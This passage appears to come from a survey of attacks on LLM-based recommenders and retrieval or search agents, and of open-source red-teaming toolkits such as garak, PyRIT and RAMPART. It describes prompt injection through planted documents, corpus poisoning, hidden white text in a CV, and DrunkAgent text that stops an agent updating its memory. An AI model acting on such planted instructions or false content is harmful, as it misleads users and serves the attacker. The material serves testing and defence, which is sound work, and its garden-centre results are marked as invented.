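Fake interactions are the oldest of these attacks, and they have the most developed test software. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) built *RecAD*, a library for testing attacks on conventional recommenders, which learn from interactions and do not read item text. A full test has four steps:

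1. The library loads a dataset of interactions and gives the attacker all, some or none of it.
2. An attack model generates fake users and adds them to the training data.
3. A defence model, if the tester has chosen one, removes the users it considers fake.
4. The recommender trains on what remains, and the library measures how often it recommends the target item.

*RecAD* defines an attacker's access partly by what data they can see. A white-box attacker has the whole training set and the model, a grey-box attacker has part of the training set, and a black-box attacker sees only the recommendations shown to a few accounts of their own. The paper lists seven datasets and uses three in its experiments. The table shows the hit ratio at 50, which is the share of users whose top 50 recommendations include the target item.

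| Attack | Access | MovieLens-1M | Yelp | Amazon games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.0% | 3.8% | 0.03% |
| Random | White-box | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| WGAN | White-box | 1.5% | 2.5% | 20.4% |
| AIA | 20% of the data | 4.6% | 4.7% | 42.8% |
| AUSH | 20% of the data | 4.3% | 3.9% | 43.9% |
| Legup | 20% of the data | 2.8% | 1.6% | 22.9% |

AIA and AUSH reach more than 40% on Amazon games but gain less than two percentage points on the other datasets. The Amazon dataset has only 38,596 interactions, compared with 567,533 for MovieLens and over 1.3 million for Yelp, so each fake user may have more influence there. Readers can't check this explanation, because the paper does not give the number of fake users. According to the abstract, the library standardises attack budgets and running logs, among other things, but the paper gives no budget for these experiments and hardly describes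 the logs.

The comparison of defences has a similar problem, because the detectors appear to have been tested on data with different shares of fake users. BayesDetector, which learns from labelled examples, finds about 91% of the fake users, while PCASelectUser, which needs no labels, finds at most 6%. The reported precision and recall imply that about 39% of the users in BayesDetector's test were fake, compared with about 5% in PCASelectUser's. With 5% fake users and the same error rates, BayesDetector's precision would fall from about 91% to 46%, so more than half of the accounts it flagged would belong to real customers.

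Removing suspected fake users doesn't always help. On MovieLens, the targets of two attacks, WGAN and AverageAttack, ranked higher after PCASelectUser filtered the data than before. Wang, Ye and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both how many fake users a defence finds and how the recommender behaves after filtering.

It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the *RecAD* library. Its package page lists a single release, version 0.0.2. Its GitHub page includes a defence example that the package page lacks, so someone has probably edited the repository since that release. Neither page lists an LLM-based recommender. The three available victims (the recommenders under attack) are the conventional models MF, LightGCN and NCF. The 2023 paper named LLM-based recommenders as future work.

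A tester could add a recommender built on an LLM, since the library accepts new victim models. But its attack interface produces fake users, so testing attacks that edit titles or agent memories would require new code. *ARLib*, by Ma, Wang and Li, offers ten recommenders and 14 poisoning attacks, but none of its recommenders is built on an LLM either.

### Small edits to item titles

Researchers mostly build their own tests for LLM-based recommenders. In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (2024), Zhang, Liu and colleagues changed only item titles, after the recommender had finished training. They tested this attack on four models. RecFormer uses the titles in a user's history and can rank the whole catalogue. P5 combines a user ID with item titles. TALLRec gives a yes-or-no prediction of whether the user would like an item, and CoLLM does the same with additional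 learned features for the user and the item.

The data came from three categories of Amazon reviews, and a random 10% of the items were targets. For RecFormer, the main measure was exposure, the share of users whose top 50 recommendations included the target item. The other three victim models could not rank the full catalogue, so for them the study measured the average predicted probability that a user would want the item. The table shows the average exposure on RecFormer.

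| Change to the title | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28% | 0.46% | 0.44% |
| Positive words added | 0.24% | 0.39% | 0.44% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 0.58% | 0.55% |
| Words replaced by TextFooler | 1.55% | 2.84% | 2.23% |

TextFooler, an attack designed for text classifiers, replaces words with similar ones and keeps the changes that raise the item's score. It raised exposure to five to six times its original level, though even then fewer than 3% of users would see the item. Zhang and colleagues say even the simplest word insertion can raise exposure to some extent, but on RecFormer it lowered exposure in two categories and left it unchanged in the third.

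The paper also tested four shilling attacks, which add fake users, on RecFormer. In the sports category, exposure was between 0.28% and 0.30% with the attacks and 0.29% without them. The paper's explanation is that LLM-based recommenders rely mainly on text, so fake ratings matter less.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in a pilot experiment for *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*. The recommenders they attacked, MoRec and UniSRec, also represent items by their text alone, and the data again came from a dataset called Beauty. TextFooler and a similar attack never raised the hit ratio at 50 above 0.1%. Adding fake users did raise it, and adding more raised it further, though the researchers consider such an attack unrealistically expensive even when the fake users number only 0.1% of all users.

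The choice of targets may partly explain the conflicting results on text edits. Wang, Gao and colleagues chose items that had almost no chance of being recommended. A sixfold increase in exposure from 0.01% to 0.06% would count as a failure in their experiment but as a large relative gain in the other. The victim models also process text differently, and Wang, Gao and colleagues suspect that the extra encoding step in theirs weakens the effect of small edits.

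The TextSimu paper concludes that attacks on recommenders need not be limited to small edits. An attacker who wants to fool a text classifier has to keep changes subtle, but a seller can rewrite a whole product description. TextSimu uses several LLM agents to rewrite the target item's text so that it resembles that of popular items. The attack assumes that the attacker can collect some popular items and get limited feedback from the recommender. The paper also proposes a defence, RewriteDetection, which shows a language model the first part of a description, asks it to predict the rest, and compares the prediction with the real text.

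### Insertions into the user's prompt or history

In *CheatAgent* (2024), Ning, Wang and colleagues attack a recommender by inserting up to three words into the prompt or up to three items into the user's history. They aim to make that user's recommendations worse, not to promote a particular product.

The attack first hides parts of the input one at a time to find which affect the recommendation most. A language model then proposes insertions for those places and improves using feedback from the recommender. The attack was tested on P5 and TALLRec with datasets covering films (MovieLens-1M), music (LastFM) and online shopping (Taobao).

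Ning and colleagues report an "attack success rate", but it is not a share of successful cases. They define it as the relative fall in a measure of recommendation quality, such as the hit ratio:

ASR = 1 − (hit ratio under attack / hit ratio without attack)

In this formula, a hit means the item the user chose next is among the top recommendations. The table shows results for P5's top five recommendations.

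| Dataset | Hit ratio without attack | Hit ratio under attack | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 21.2% | 6.1% | 71% |
| LastFM | 4.0% | 1.2% | 70% |
| Taobao | 14.2% | 9.9% | 31% |

The attack success rate (ASR) is almost the same on MovieLens and LastFM, but the attack lowers the share of correct recommendations by 15 percentage points on MovieLens and about three on LastFM. Even without the attack, the recommender missed the right item 96% of the time on LastFM. Inserting random words into the prompt cut the MovieLens hit ratio by only 8%, so most of the attack's effect on that dataset comes from choosing the insertions well.

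*CheatAgent* is described as a black-box attack, but it assumes a lot of access. The attacker needs the model's output probabilities and must be able to change someone else's prompt or history. The attacker also needs to know which item the user would really choose, because the search looks for insertions that make the model less likely to name that item. An outsider would rarely know this. Yang and colleagues call the assumption about changing prompts and histories unrealistic. *RecAD* leaves out attacks that change real users' histories for a similar reason, arguing that platforms can easily detect and block them. *CheatAgent* therefore shows more about how sensitive these models are to small changes in their input than about what a dishonest seller could do.

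### Attacks on an agent's memory

Yang and colleagues test their attack, DrunkAgent, in which a seller can edit only the description of their own product. The attack combines a persuasive description with instructions meant to stop the item's agent from updating its memory. If this works, the seller's text stays in the memory and later recommendations keep using it.

The attacker tunes the text on a stand-in recommender built on Llama 3 8B and never queries the real one. The tests covered AgentCF, in which users and items are agents with memories, and two variants: AgentRAG, which adds retrieval, and AgentSEQ, which uses the order of past purchases. All three ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. Each user's list contained the target item and nine random items the user had not interacted with. The table shows how often the target ranked first, without the attack and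 then with it.

| Victim | CDs and vinyl | Office products | Musical instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCF | 5% / 40% | 3% / 24% | 4% / 23% |
| AgentRAG | 5% / 31% | 5% / 18% | 2% / 13% |
| AgentSEQ | 4% / 49% | 3% / 14% | 1% / 14% |

The paper says at one point that the attack always moves the target to first place, but in its results this happened only 13% to 49% of the time. When the attack works, it usually puts the item first rather than just moving it up. On AgentCF with CDs, for example, 40% of targets ranked first and only another 3% ranked second or third.

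The percentages are consistent with 97 to 99 users per cell, which gives margins of error of about 7 to 10 points. The attack clearly works on CDs, but comparisons between victims are less certain. Yang and colleagues describe AgentRAG as more robust than the other two, yet AgentSEQ had a lower rate for office products and almost the same rate for instruments. DrunkAgent's advantage over simpler attacks also varies. On AgentSEQ with office products, an attack that only inserts punctuation put the target first for 12% of users, and DrunkAgent did so for 14%.

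### No shared benchmark

All four studies call their attacks black-box, but they give the attacker very different powers.

| Study | What the attacker edits | Feedback from the victim | Goal | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Title of their own item | Scores from about 30 to 210 queries per title | Promote the item | Share of users with the item in the top 50 |
| Wang, Gao and colleagues | Whole text of their own item | Limited recommendation results | Promote the item | Hit ratio at 50 |
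| Ning and colleagues | A user's prompt or history | Output probabilities | Make recommendations worse | Relative fall in quality |
| Yang and colleagues | Description of their own item | None | Promote the item | Share of lists of ten with the item near the top |

The results of these tests can't be converted to a common scale. An item in a random list of ten has a 10% chance of ranking first, whereas an item in a full catalogue may have a far smaller chance of reaching the top 50. Zhang and colleagues and Ning and colleagues both attack P5 and TALLRec, but one attack is meant to promote items and the other to degrade recommendations, and the datasets differ. Testing a shilling attack requires retraining the recommender, and the result depends on how many fake users the tester allows.

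A search of arXiv for papers from 2025 onwards found no shared attack benchmark or toolkit for LLM-based or agentic recommenders. One may exist, since the search used only two queries and did not cover code repositories or the wider web. The survey by Wang, Cui and colleagues describes evaluation in the field as highly fragmented and calls for comprehensive benchmarks of attacks, which is consistent with the search result.

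Researchers continue to publish separate attacks. *C3H* (2026) targets recommenders that use multimodal models, and *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) considers attackers who do not know the platform's prompt. Defences are also hard to compare. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) found that existing defences had limited effect against data poisoning. *GuardAgent* (2026) proposes an agent that detects promotional edits to item text, and argues that no existing defence against prompt injection is tailored to recommendation. RewriteDetection does target manipulated item text, but comparing it fairly with *GuardAgent* would require running both on the same edited items and the same recommender.

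## Open-source red-teaming toolkits

Most of the benchmarks described so far come with their own questions and documents, so a company can't use them directly to test an assistant that answers from the company's manuals. A toolkit works with any system the tester connects to it. But several of the best-known toolkits are mainly for testing models and chatbots, and some of their retrieval tests simply put a fake retrieved document in the prompt.

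### The parts that toolkits share

Most toolkits have the same five parts. An adapter passes text to the system under test and returns its output. An attack source supplies the inputs from a fixed list or a language model that writes new ones. Transformations change an attack's form, for instance by translating it or putting it into a PDF. A scorer decides whether the attack worked, and a log stores the inputs, outputs and verdicts. The table gives the names of these parts in garak, a vulnerability scanner from NVIDIA, and PyRIT, a Microsoft framework for security professionals.

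| Part | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Generator | Target |
| Source of attacks | Probe | Dataset and attack technique |
| Transformation | Buff | Converter |
| Scorer | Detector | Scorer |
| Log | Full report and list of successful attacks | Memory |

According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the tester typically starts a run by naming a model and, optionally, the probes to use. garak sends each prompt ten times by default, runs the probe's recommended detectors on the outputs, and prints how many passed. A result of 840/840 means that all 840 outputs seemed acceptable. At the default setting, they would come from only 84 prompts, which is much weaker evidence than 840 different attacks. According to AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, version 0.14.1 added confidence intervals for success rates. Their width should depend on whether garak resamples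 whole prompts or single outputs.

### Getting a document into the system

A toolkit whose adapter only sends prompts controls the user's question but not the retrieved documents, so it can't deliver an attack through a document on its own.

The probes in NVIDIA's *garak.probes.latentinjection* imitate a retrieved document inside a prompt. A template combines a request, such as to summarise a document, with text that contains a hidden injection. This is a reasonable test of a bare model. But if the target is a complete RAG assistant, the retriever will use the whole prompt as its query, and the injection will reach the model as part of the user's message. The test then bypasses any defence that cleans retrieved documents or tells the model to distrust them.

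To test a system's real retrieval path, a toolkit needs write access to a test index. It has to plant a document, wait for the system to index it, and delete it after the test. For a search agent, the equivalent is a hook on the search tool, like the one in SafeSearch.

The toolkit also needs to record what the system retrieved. Without that record, testers can't tell whether a safe answer means the model resisted an adversarial document or never received it, which require different fixes.

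### Seven toolkits compared

The table covers toolkits with at least one test aimed at retrieval. The version numbers were the latest on the package pages at various dates between May and October 2026, so newer releases may exist.

| Toolkit | Version and licence | Tests for retrieval systems | Plants documents? | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak (NVIDIA) | 0.15.0, Apache 2.0 | Injections inside a document in the prompt | No | Detectors, such as lists of trigger words |
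| DeepTeam (Confident AI) | 1.0.9, Apache 2.0 | Hidden instructions in retrieved content, access to data across isolation boundaries | No | LLM judge, pass or fail |
| Promptfoo | Open source | Poisoned documents, extraction of whole documents | Writes them, but the tester adds them | Comparison with the attack's intended results |
| PyRIT (Microsoft) | 1.1.0, MIT | Injections in uploaded files | Yes, by uploading a file | Chosen by the tester, often a language model |
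| RAMPART (Microsoft) | Open source | Injections in documents, emails and other data sources | Yes, through code the tester supplies | Checks on tool calls, side effects and text |
| *raginject* | 0.12.0, Apache 2.0 | 52 injections, 7 attacks on the retriever | Yes | Forbidden words, with an optional LLM judge |
| *VexRAG* | 0.2.1 | PoisonedRAG and HijackRAG | Yes | Correctness of the answer |

DeepTeam has the longest list of features, covering more than 50 vulnerabilities and more than 20 attack methods. But in the quick start of Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework*, the adapter is a function that takes one string and returns another, so it can't pass documents separately or report which ones the system retrieved. DeepTeam also generates its attacks during the run, so two runs may contain different cases.

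Promptfoo's *RAG Poisoning* describes a tool that takes existing documents and produces altered copies, each with the answer it is meant to cause. The tester adds the copies to the index and runs a scan that looks for those answers. The command that generates the copies sends the full text of each document, the goal of the attack and the tester's account email to a remote server. It has no local alternative and stops with an error if remote generation is switched off. Anyone testing an assistant that uses confidential manuals should therefore write substitute documents first. Promptfoo's *RAG Document Exfiltration Plugin* describes a separate test that uses only queries to check whether the assistant will reveal whole documents.

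In Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA) Workflow*, PyRIT uploads a file containing the attack to cloud storage and then triggers an AI system that summarises uploaded files. If testers can't automate the second step, a variant in Microsoft's *pyrit executor workflow* pauses so that they can trigger the system by hand and paste in its output.

Microsoft built RAMPART on PyRIT and released it in May 2026. *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (Microsoft, 2026) describes PyRIT as a tool for security researchers examining a finished system, and RAMPART as a tool for engineers who are still building a system. Engineers write RAMPART tests in pytest, a common Python testing framework, and can run them whenever the code changes.

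Microsoft's *XPIA* sets out the steps of such a test. RAMPART plants the content in a data source, waits for indexing, sends an innocent request, such as asking the agent to summarize some reports, and checks what the agent did. It removes the content even if the test crashes. The tester writes the code that connects RAMPART to the data source. The same mechanism could presumably modify a search tool's results, though the documented examples use files and attachments.

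RAMPART marks an apparently safe result as "undetermined" if the adapter returns only text and reports no tool calls, because the agent may have called tools that the adapter cannot detect. The documentation describes no similar rule for cases where the agent never retrieved the planted document.

*raginject* has such a rule. It leaves a case out of the score if the planted document isn't among the sources returned with the answer. Its own comparison, dated October 2026, lists this check as missing from Promptfoo, garak, PyRIT and the testing tool Giskard. The comparison is by a competitor and covers only documented features, but the documentation of the first three tools supports it. *raginject* has no multi-turn attacks and doesn't generate new attacks, because its developer wants every run to contain the same cases.

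*VexRAG* is the closest of the seven toolkits to the research on corpus poisoning. It generates false passages with the published PoisonedRAG and HijackRAG methods, plants them in a Qdrant, Chroma, FAISS or file-based index, and measures whether the answers are still correct. It removes the passages by default, but an interrupted run can leave some behind. The tool is at an early stage, and according to its page, any release before 1.0 may break existing configurations.

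### A planted CV that was retrieved but not chosen

A test run printed in Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA)* shows how much a missing scorer and incomplete clean-up can matter. The target is a demonstration recruiter program that runs on the tester's computer, searches a set of CVs and picks the best candidate. PyRIT adds tiny white text to the CV of a fictional applicant, Jonathon Sanchez. The text describes jobs and skills he doesn't have. Microsoft calls this prompt injection, but it is closer to corpus poisoning because the hidden text contains false evidence and no instructions.

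The planted CV ranked first in the search, with a vector distance of 0.315, compared with 0.476 for the nearest genuine candidate. But the attack failed at its goal, since the recruiter gave the CV a match score of 0 and chose Joel Daniels, who scored 5 out of 10.

The demonstration set no scorer, so PyRIT returned the recruiter's response without judging whether the attack worked. Under the instructions, the attack succeeds if the top candidate is Sanchez. A scorer would report success if it checked the first name in the candidate list, but failure if it checked the final decision.

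The list of five candidates also contains two copies of the planted CV. Their file names appear to be timestamps. One matches the time of the printed run and the other is six minutes earlier, so the older copy was probably left over from a previous run. In a test of how often a single planted document succeeds, this would have given the attacker two documents instead of one without anyone noticing.

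### A test on a private index

The garden centre could use the workflow of *raginject* to test its assistant safely. The results in this example are invented.

The tester first copies the advice sheets into a separate index that no customer can reach, and connects a test copy of the assistant to it. The assistant must return each answer with the names of the documents it retrieved. The tester also supplies two short functions, one to add a document to the index and one to remove a document from it.

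The false document is an advice sheet that gives 17 January as the best date to reseed a lawn. The exact date serves as a canary, a phrase that has no other reason to appear in an answer. Because the sheet contains no instructions to the model, the test measures whether the assistant accepts a false claim rather than whether it follows a command.

For the clean run, the tester writes 20 questions customers might ask about reseeding and puts them to the assistant before adding the sheet. Suppose the assistant gives the right season for 18 of them and never mentions 17 January. For each question in the attacked run, the software adds the sheet, asks the question, checks the returned sources and deletes the sheet. The table shows four entries from the log.

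| Question | Sheet retrieved? | Answer | Keyword scorer | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When should I reseed my lawn? | Yes | From 17 January | Success | Success |
| Which month is best for new grass? | Yes | September; one sheet says 17 January, but the soil is too cold | Success | Failure |
| Can I sow grass seed in winter? | Yes | Yes, from the middle of January | Failure | Success |
| How do I repair bare patches? | No | Rake the soil and sow in September | Not scored | Not scored |

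Suppose the assistant retrieves the sheet for 14 of the 20 questions, and the keyword scorer finds the date in nine of those answers. A human reader then removes two answers that mention the date only to reject it, and adds one that accepts the false advice in different words.

| Measure | Keyword scorer | Human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval success | 14 / 20 (70%) | 14 / 20 (70%) |
| Success once retrieved | 9 / 14 (64%) | 8 / 14 (57%) |
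| End-to-end ASR | 9 / 20 (45%) | 8 / 20 (40%) |

The clean run had no successes, so the net effect is also 40 percentage points. All 20 questions concern one false sheet, so the figure is weak evidence of how the assistant would handle other false sheets.

Unlike all of these, the headline score in *raginject* is the share of retrieved attacks that the system blocked, which here is 5/14, or 0.36, with the keyword scorer. Suppose the garden centre makes the retriever prefer sheets with a named approver. The assistant then retrieves the false sheet for three questions and repeats its date for two of them. The end-to-end ASR falls from 45% to 10%, but the headline score also falls, from 0.36 to 0.33. A build set to fail when the score drops by more than 0.02 would fail even though the defence worked. The tool prints retrieval and end-to-end rates on a separate line, and these are better for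 testing changes to the retriever.

After the last run, the tester searches the index for leftover planted documents and repeats the clean run to check that the answers have returned to normal.

The wording of the planted document strongly affects the retrieval rate. *raginject* can copy the real document that best matches a question and insert an attack into the copy. In a collection of 3,914 pages, such copies reached the top four results about half the time. When the developer put the question at the start of the copy, as PoisonedRAG does, all 12 test copies reached the top four, though a true rate of 78% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. This version assumes an attacker who knows the question, so its retrieval rate is a worst case.

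### How reliable the scorers are

No independent study appears to have compared these toolkits on the same retrieval system. The available figures each cover one tool and come mostly from the tools' developers.

*raginject*'s developer ran the tool's 52 injections on five models from 2024 and 2025, with and without a defence in the system prompt. The test put the documents directly into the model's context, so it measured only the generation stage. A language model then checked every success the keyword scorer reported.

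| Model | Attacks blocked, no defence | Attacks blocked, defence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% | 75% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 100% |

The developer warns against reading these results as a safety ranking. With 52 cases, the nine-point difference between the two Claude models without a defence is well within the margin of error. The improvement from the defence prompt is much larger for the other three models. This improvement contrasts with SafeSearch, where reminding agents about unreliable websites had little effect. One likely reason is that a model can follow a prompt to ignore all commands in retrieved text, but the prompt can't specify which factual claims are false.

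Keyword scores are hard to compare between models because a model that explains its refusals can look less secure than one that doesn't. In the same test, the extra check raised one model's score by 8 percentage points and left two others' scores unchanged. The model that gained had often refused an injected instruction but named the forbidden phrase in its explanation, which the keyword scorer counted as obedience.

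This check can only raise a score, because the language model rereads only reported successes. In the example above, it would correct the verdict on the answer that rejects 17 January but miss the answer that recommends the middle of January. Guo and Wei found that most of the successes their detector missed were also paraphrases. Testers who use this option should also read a sample of the answers reported as blocked.

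garak's latent-injection results raise the same question about trigger words. A February 2026 entry in AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 passed 55 of 256 attempts (21%). The trigger-word detector counted the other 79% as failures, but without human labels it isn't clear how many outputs obeyed the injection and how many only repeated the words. The test also placed the text directly in the prompt, so the 79% leaves out retrieval.

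RAMPART can avoid some of these errors because many of its tests look for actions, such as sending an email to a particular address, which are easier to establish than whether an answer endorses a claim. But Microsoft's *Authoring Tests* warns that the check for tool calls never detects anything if the adapter returns only text. One documented example of a text check treats a response as compliant if it contains neither "I can't" nor "I cannot", so a refusal worded as "I won't" would count as a successful attack. The keyword test in the study of harmful requests to deep research agents had the same weakness.

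An agent can behave differently from run to run even when the scoring is accurate, so RAMPART lets a tester run each test several times and set the share of runs that must be safe. The documentation gives examples with five runs and three runs, both with a threshold of 80%. A five-run test can still pass with one successful attack, but a three-run test can't, because two safe runs out of three is only 67%. If the runs are independent, the chance of passing is as follows.

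| True attack success rate | Passes with five runs | Passes with three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 86% |
| 20% | 74% | 51% |
| 40% | 34% | 22% |

An agent that fails 40% of the time would pass the five-run test about one time in three. If a developer repeated a failed test up to twice, the agent's chance of passing would rise to 71%. With an 80% threshold, an agent can also pass when an attack works on one reader in five, which could be many people if the planted document stays in a shared index for weeks.

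Rubin Lake's *PyRIT Assess*, a review by a consultancy that sells implementation work, advises teams not to let PyRIT scores block a software release. The review notes that the language models used as scorers give varying results and false positives, as Microsoft acknowledges in its documentation. Teams can follow both this advice and Microsoft's recommendation to use RAMPART as a release check if the check relies on observed actions and people review the verdicts of LLM judges.

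### Toolkits and research code

Code released with benchmarks is usually better than a toolkit for comparing systems, because it comes with published results for several models or attacks. A toolkit's results can usually be compared only with earlier results from the same system. *raginject*'s developer recommends using it mainly for that kind of comparison.

Benchmarks also tend to include controls that toolkits leave to the tester, such as the clean runs in SafeSearch and the harmless counterpart pages in OpenRAG-Soc. The injection workflows in RAMPART and *raginject* don't start with a clean run. A RAMPART tester could add one as a "probe", which Microsoft says passes when the agent shows a desired behaviour. PyRIT's recruiter demonstration is similar to a ranking benchmark, but it runs only one query, once.

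Toolkits are better for testing the system people will use. Its retriever, prompt, permissions and document formats may differ from those in a research setup, and each difference can change the result. Toolkits also handle practical work that researchers can skip in a one-time experiment, such as waiting for an index to update, removing planted documents and repeating old attacks after every code change. Developers can also turn a real incident into a permanent test.

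Maintenance is another advantage. The page for Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)* lists 21 releases, compared with one for RecAD, the research library for attacks on recommenders. But Rubin Lake reports that PyRIT 1.0.0, released on 24 July 2026, renamed central parts of the software and changed how it stores conversations, so users need to convert older scripts and saved results. The recruiter demonstration still uses names from before that release.

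Testers can add published attacks to a toolkit, as *VexRAG* does with PoisonedRAG. The reimplemented attack may be weaker than the original, as PoisonedRAG was in RAG Security Bench. Testers should therefore try it on a public dataset first, to help rule out a weak copy as the cause of a low success rate on a private index.

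## Which attacks the benchmarks cover and which they miss

Most benchmarks for generative information retrieval systems test an attacker who publishes new text and tries to get it into an answer. Few test someone who edits a trusted page, and almost none test someone who controls the search service. Luo and colleagues define seven levels of attacker:

- *C0*: there is no attacker, and the system fails by itself, for example by inventing a reference.
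- *C1*: the attacker publishes their own pages, without knowing the user's queries or controlling search rankings.
- *C2*: the attacker edits existing pages that agents often retrieve, such as forum threads.
- *C3*: the attacker inserts entries into the search results, for instance through an advertising slot or a compromised search proxy.
- *C4*: the attacker is the user.
- *C5*: the attacker observes the agent's queries or network traffic.
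- *C6*: the attacker controls a search service, crawler, tool server or sub-agent.

These levels are presented in order from weakest to strongest, but C4 and C5 don't fit that order. Controlling search results is much harder than typing a harmful query, which anyone with an account can do. C3 and C6 also overlap, because C3 includes malicious search tools.

The levels in the table reflect what each test lets the attacker do. WARP is an attack study, but the table includes it because few other tests involve edits to existing pages.

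| Benchmark | Attack family | Pipeline stage | Attacker's access | Target system | Environment | Defences tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG Security Bench | Corpus poisoning, injection, refusal | Retrieval, generation | C1, usually knows the question | RAG, including image and agent versions | Closed collections | Yes |
| SafeRAG | Altered evidence, adverts, fake warnings | Retrieval, filtering, generation | C2, knows the question | RAG | Closed collection of Chinese news | Filters and compressors |
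| OpenRAG-Soc | Hidden instructions | Text extraction, retrieval, generation | C1 | RAG | Closed collection of web pages | Yes |
| SafeSearch (planted pages) | Misinformation, injection, adverts, bias, harmful advice | Retrieval, generation | C3 | Search and deep research agents | Real results plus one planted page | Yes |
| SearchGEO | False evidence, hidden instructions | Generation | C3 | Search agents | Saved results with planted entries | Yes |
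| HAE-GEO | False evidence with apparent confirmation | Retrieval, generation | C1 | Search agents | Closed collection of web pages | Warning prompt |
| WARP | Promotional edits to popular pages | Retrieval, generation | C2 | Deep research agents | Search results altered by software | Yes |
| Agent-Fence | 14 classes, including extra cost | All, including planning | C1 and C4 | Eight types of agent | Sandbox | No |
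| RAG-Safety-Bench | Harmful requests | Generation | C4 | RAG with small open models | Fixed documents, no retriever | No |
| CREST-Search | Queries that lead to harmful citations | Retrieval, citation | C4 | Commercial models with search | Live web | Products' own safeguards |
| MosaicLeaks | Leaks through search queries | Planning, retrieval | C5 | Research agents | Private files and fixed web pages | Yes |
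| C-SEO Bench | Benign rewriting | Generation | C1 | Models answering from a list | Fixed lists | No |
| GEO-BENCH | Rewriting and adversarial text | Reranking | C1, sometimes with ranker weights | LLM rankers | Fixed lists | Filters |
| E-GEO | Rewriting and adversarial text | Reranking | C1 | LLM rankers | Fixed lists | Warning prompt |

Luo and colleagues put SearchGEO at C1 because the attacker it describes publishes web content. But its software makes the attacker's content the top result or the top three results, which publishing a page does not guarantee. They put SafeSearch at C3, although its planted page comes last in the list of results. Counts by level therefore depend on whether one classifies a benchmark by the attacker it describes or by the test it runs.

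### What the count of 34 studies includes

Luo and colleagues coded 34 studies from January 2023 to September 2026. Only nine (26.5%) involve the planning stage, in which an agent decides what to search for. The attacker is at C1 in 23 studies, C2 in three and C3 in two, and no study covers C6. None poisons a commercial deep research product end to end.

To qualify, a study had to examine systems that start their own web searches and answer from the results, state a threat model or security goal, and report empirical results. Studies of LLM ranking and recommendation with retrieval also counted. The rules exclude vendor blogs, news reports, and studies limited to RAG over closed collections or to agents that operate websites. This leaves out RAG Security Bench, SafeRAG, OpenRAG-Soc and RAG-Safety-Bench, and any tests that companies have run privately on their own products.

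The 26.5% also depends on these rules. Fifteen of the 34 studies target generative engines or RAG pipelines, and none of those involves planning. Of the 19 studies of search and deep research agents, nine (47%) do. Planning is still missing from about half the relevant literature, but it is less neglected than the 26.5% implies.

The coding also has some omissions. CREST-Search appears to meet the inclusion rules but isn't among the 34, possibly because its title uses "web-augmented" rather than "search agent". Luo and colleagues count 14 studies that evaluate a defence, but they leave out the filters in GEO-BENCH and the activation monitor in the study of harmful requests to deep research agents, so the correct number is probably at least 16.

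Newer research partly fills the gap in testing commercial products. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) chose 56 "data voids", topics with little reliable content online, published a real web page for each, and then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted content appeared in 31% of responses overall, and in 42% when the page was on an established domain or a new one that they had manually indexed.

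These are end-to-end results, but the user's prompt always contained the terms the page was written for. A response also counted as a success if it only linked to the page or cited it with a warning, and about 27% of the cited or used content came with a warning. The 31% is therefore not comparable with an attack success rate that counts only recommendations. The products tested were ordinary search assistants rather than deep research agents.

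### Trusted pages, missing instructions and false agreement

*Edits to trusted pages* remain poorly covered. The three C2 studies are WARP, SIREN, an attack that repeatedly rewrites retrieved pages until a chosen entity comes first, and a study of how easily outsiders could add content to cited sources. After early publicity about WARP, several online communities told Zhang and colleagues that they had already been targeted with content meant to manipulate LLM answers, and they changed their moderation.

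*Manipulation without instructions* is well covered when the planted text makes a false claim, but much less work tests text that is true but misleading. Luo and colleagues cite one study, Lazy Grounding, in which entirely true but distracting evidence lowered search agents' accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Their own agenda-seeding experiment tests another form of manipulation, which introduces a made-up criterion for comparing products. Agents searched for that criterion in 72% to 88% of runs.

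But the attack did not always need to influence planning. With few competing pages, 82% of runs found the pages about the criterion in the first round of searches. In the collection with more competing pages, the attack's success rate fell from 12.5% to 6.2% when two models were limited to a single round, though the difference was not statistically significant. The collection had only 18 genuine pages for each of 20 product categories, so these percentages are weak evidence about the open web.

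Corroboration across sites is now central to HAE-GEO and SearchGEO, but the tests still lack much of the evidence that a careful reader could use to recognise a coordinated campaign. Luo and colleagues suggest using links between publishers, page histories and the time when a claim first appeared. Counting sites is not enough, since their provenance-tagging defence lowered the ASR only from 18.8% to 17.5% when the attacker put the invented criterion on two domains.

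### Long sessions and memory

Memory has received much more attention in 2026, mainly in agents that use tools. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 155 task sequences, each with up to 60 task sessions. The attacker adds text once, to the output of one tool. The benchmark then tracks whether the text enters the agent's memory, returns in later sessions and changes what the agent does. In 31 of the sequences, the memory already contains an average of 48 earlier conversations.

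The benchmark compares five memory systems and found all of them vulnerable. It has two measures of later success:

Behavioural reach = runs with at least one later success / all runs

Task-level reach = later sessions with a success / all later sessions

If an attack works in one of the 20 later sessions in every run, behavioural reach is 100% but task-level reach is 5%. Longer runs give the attack more chances to work, so behavioural reach is hard to compare between runs of different lengths. Revising the planted text for each memory system raised attack success by about 2% to 31%.

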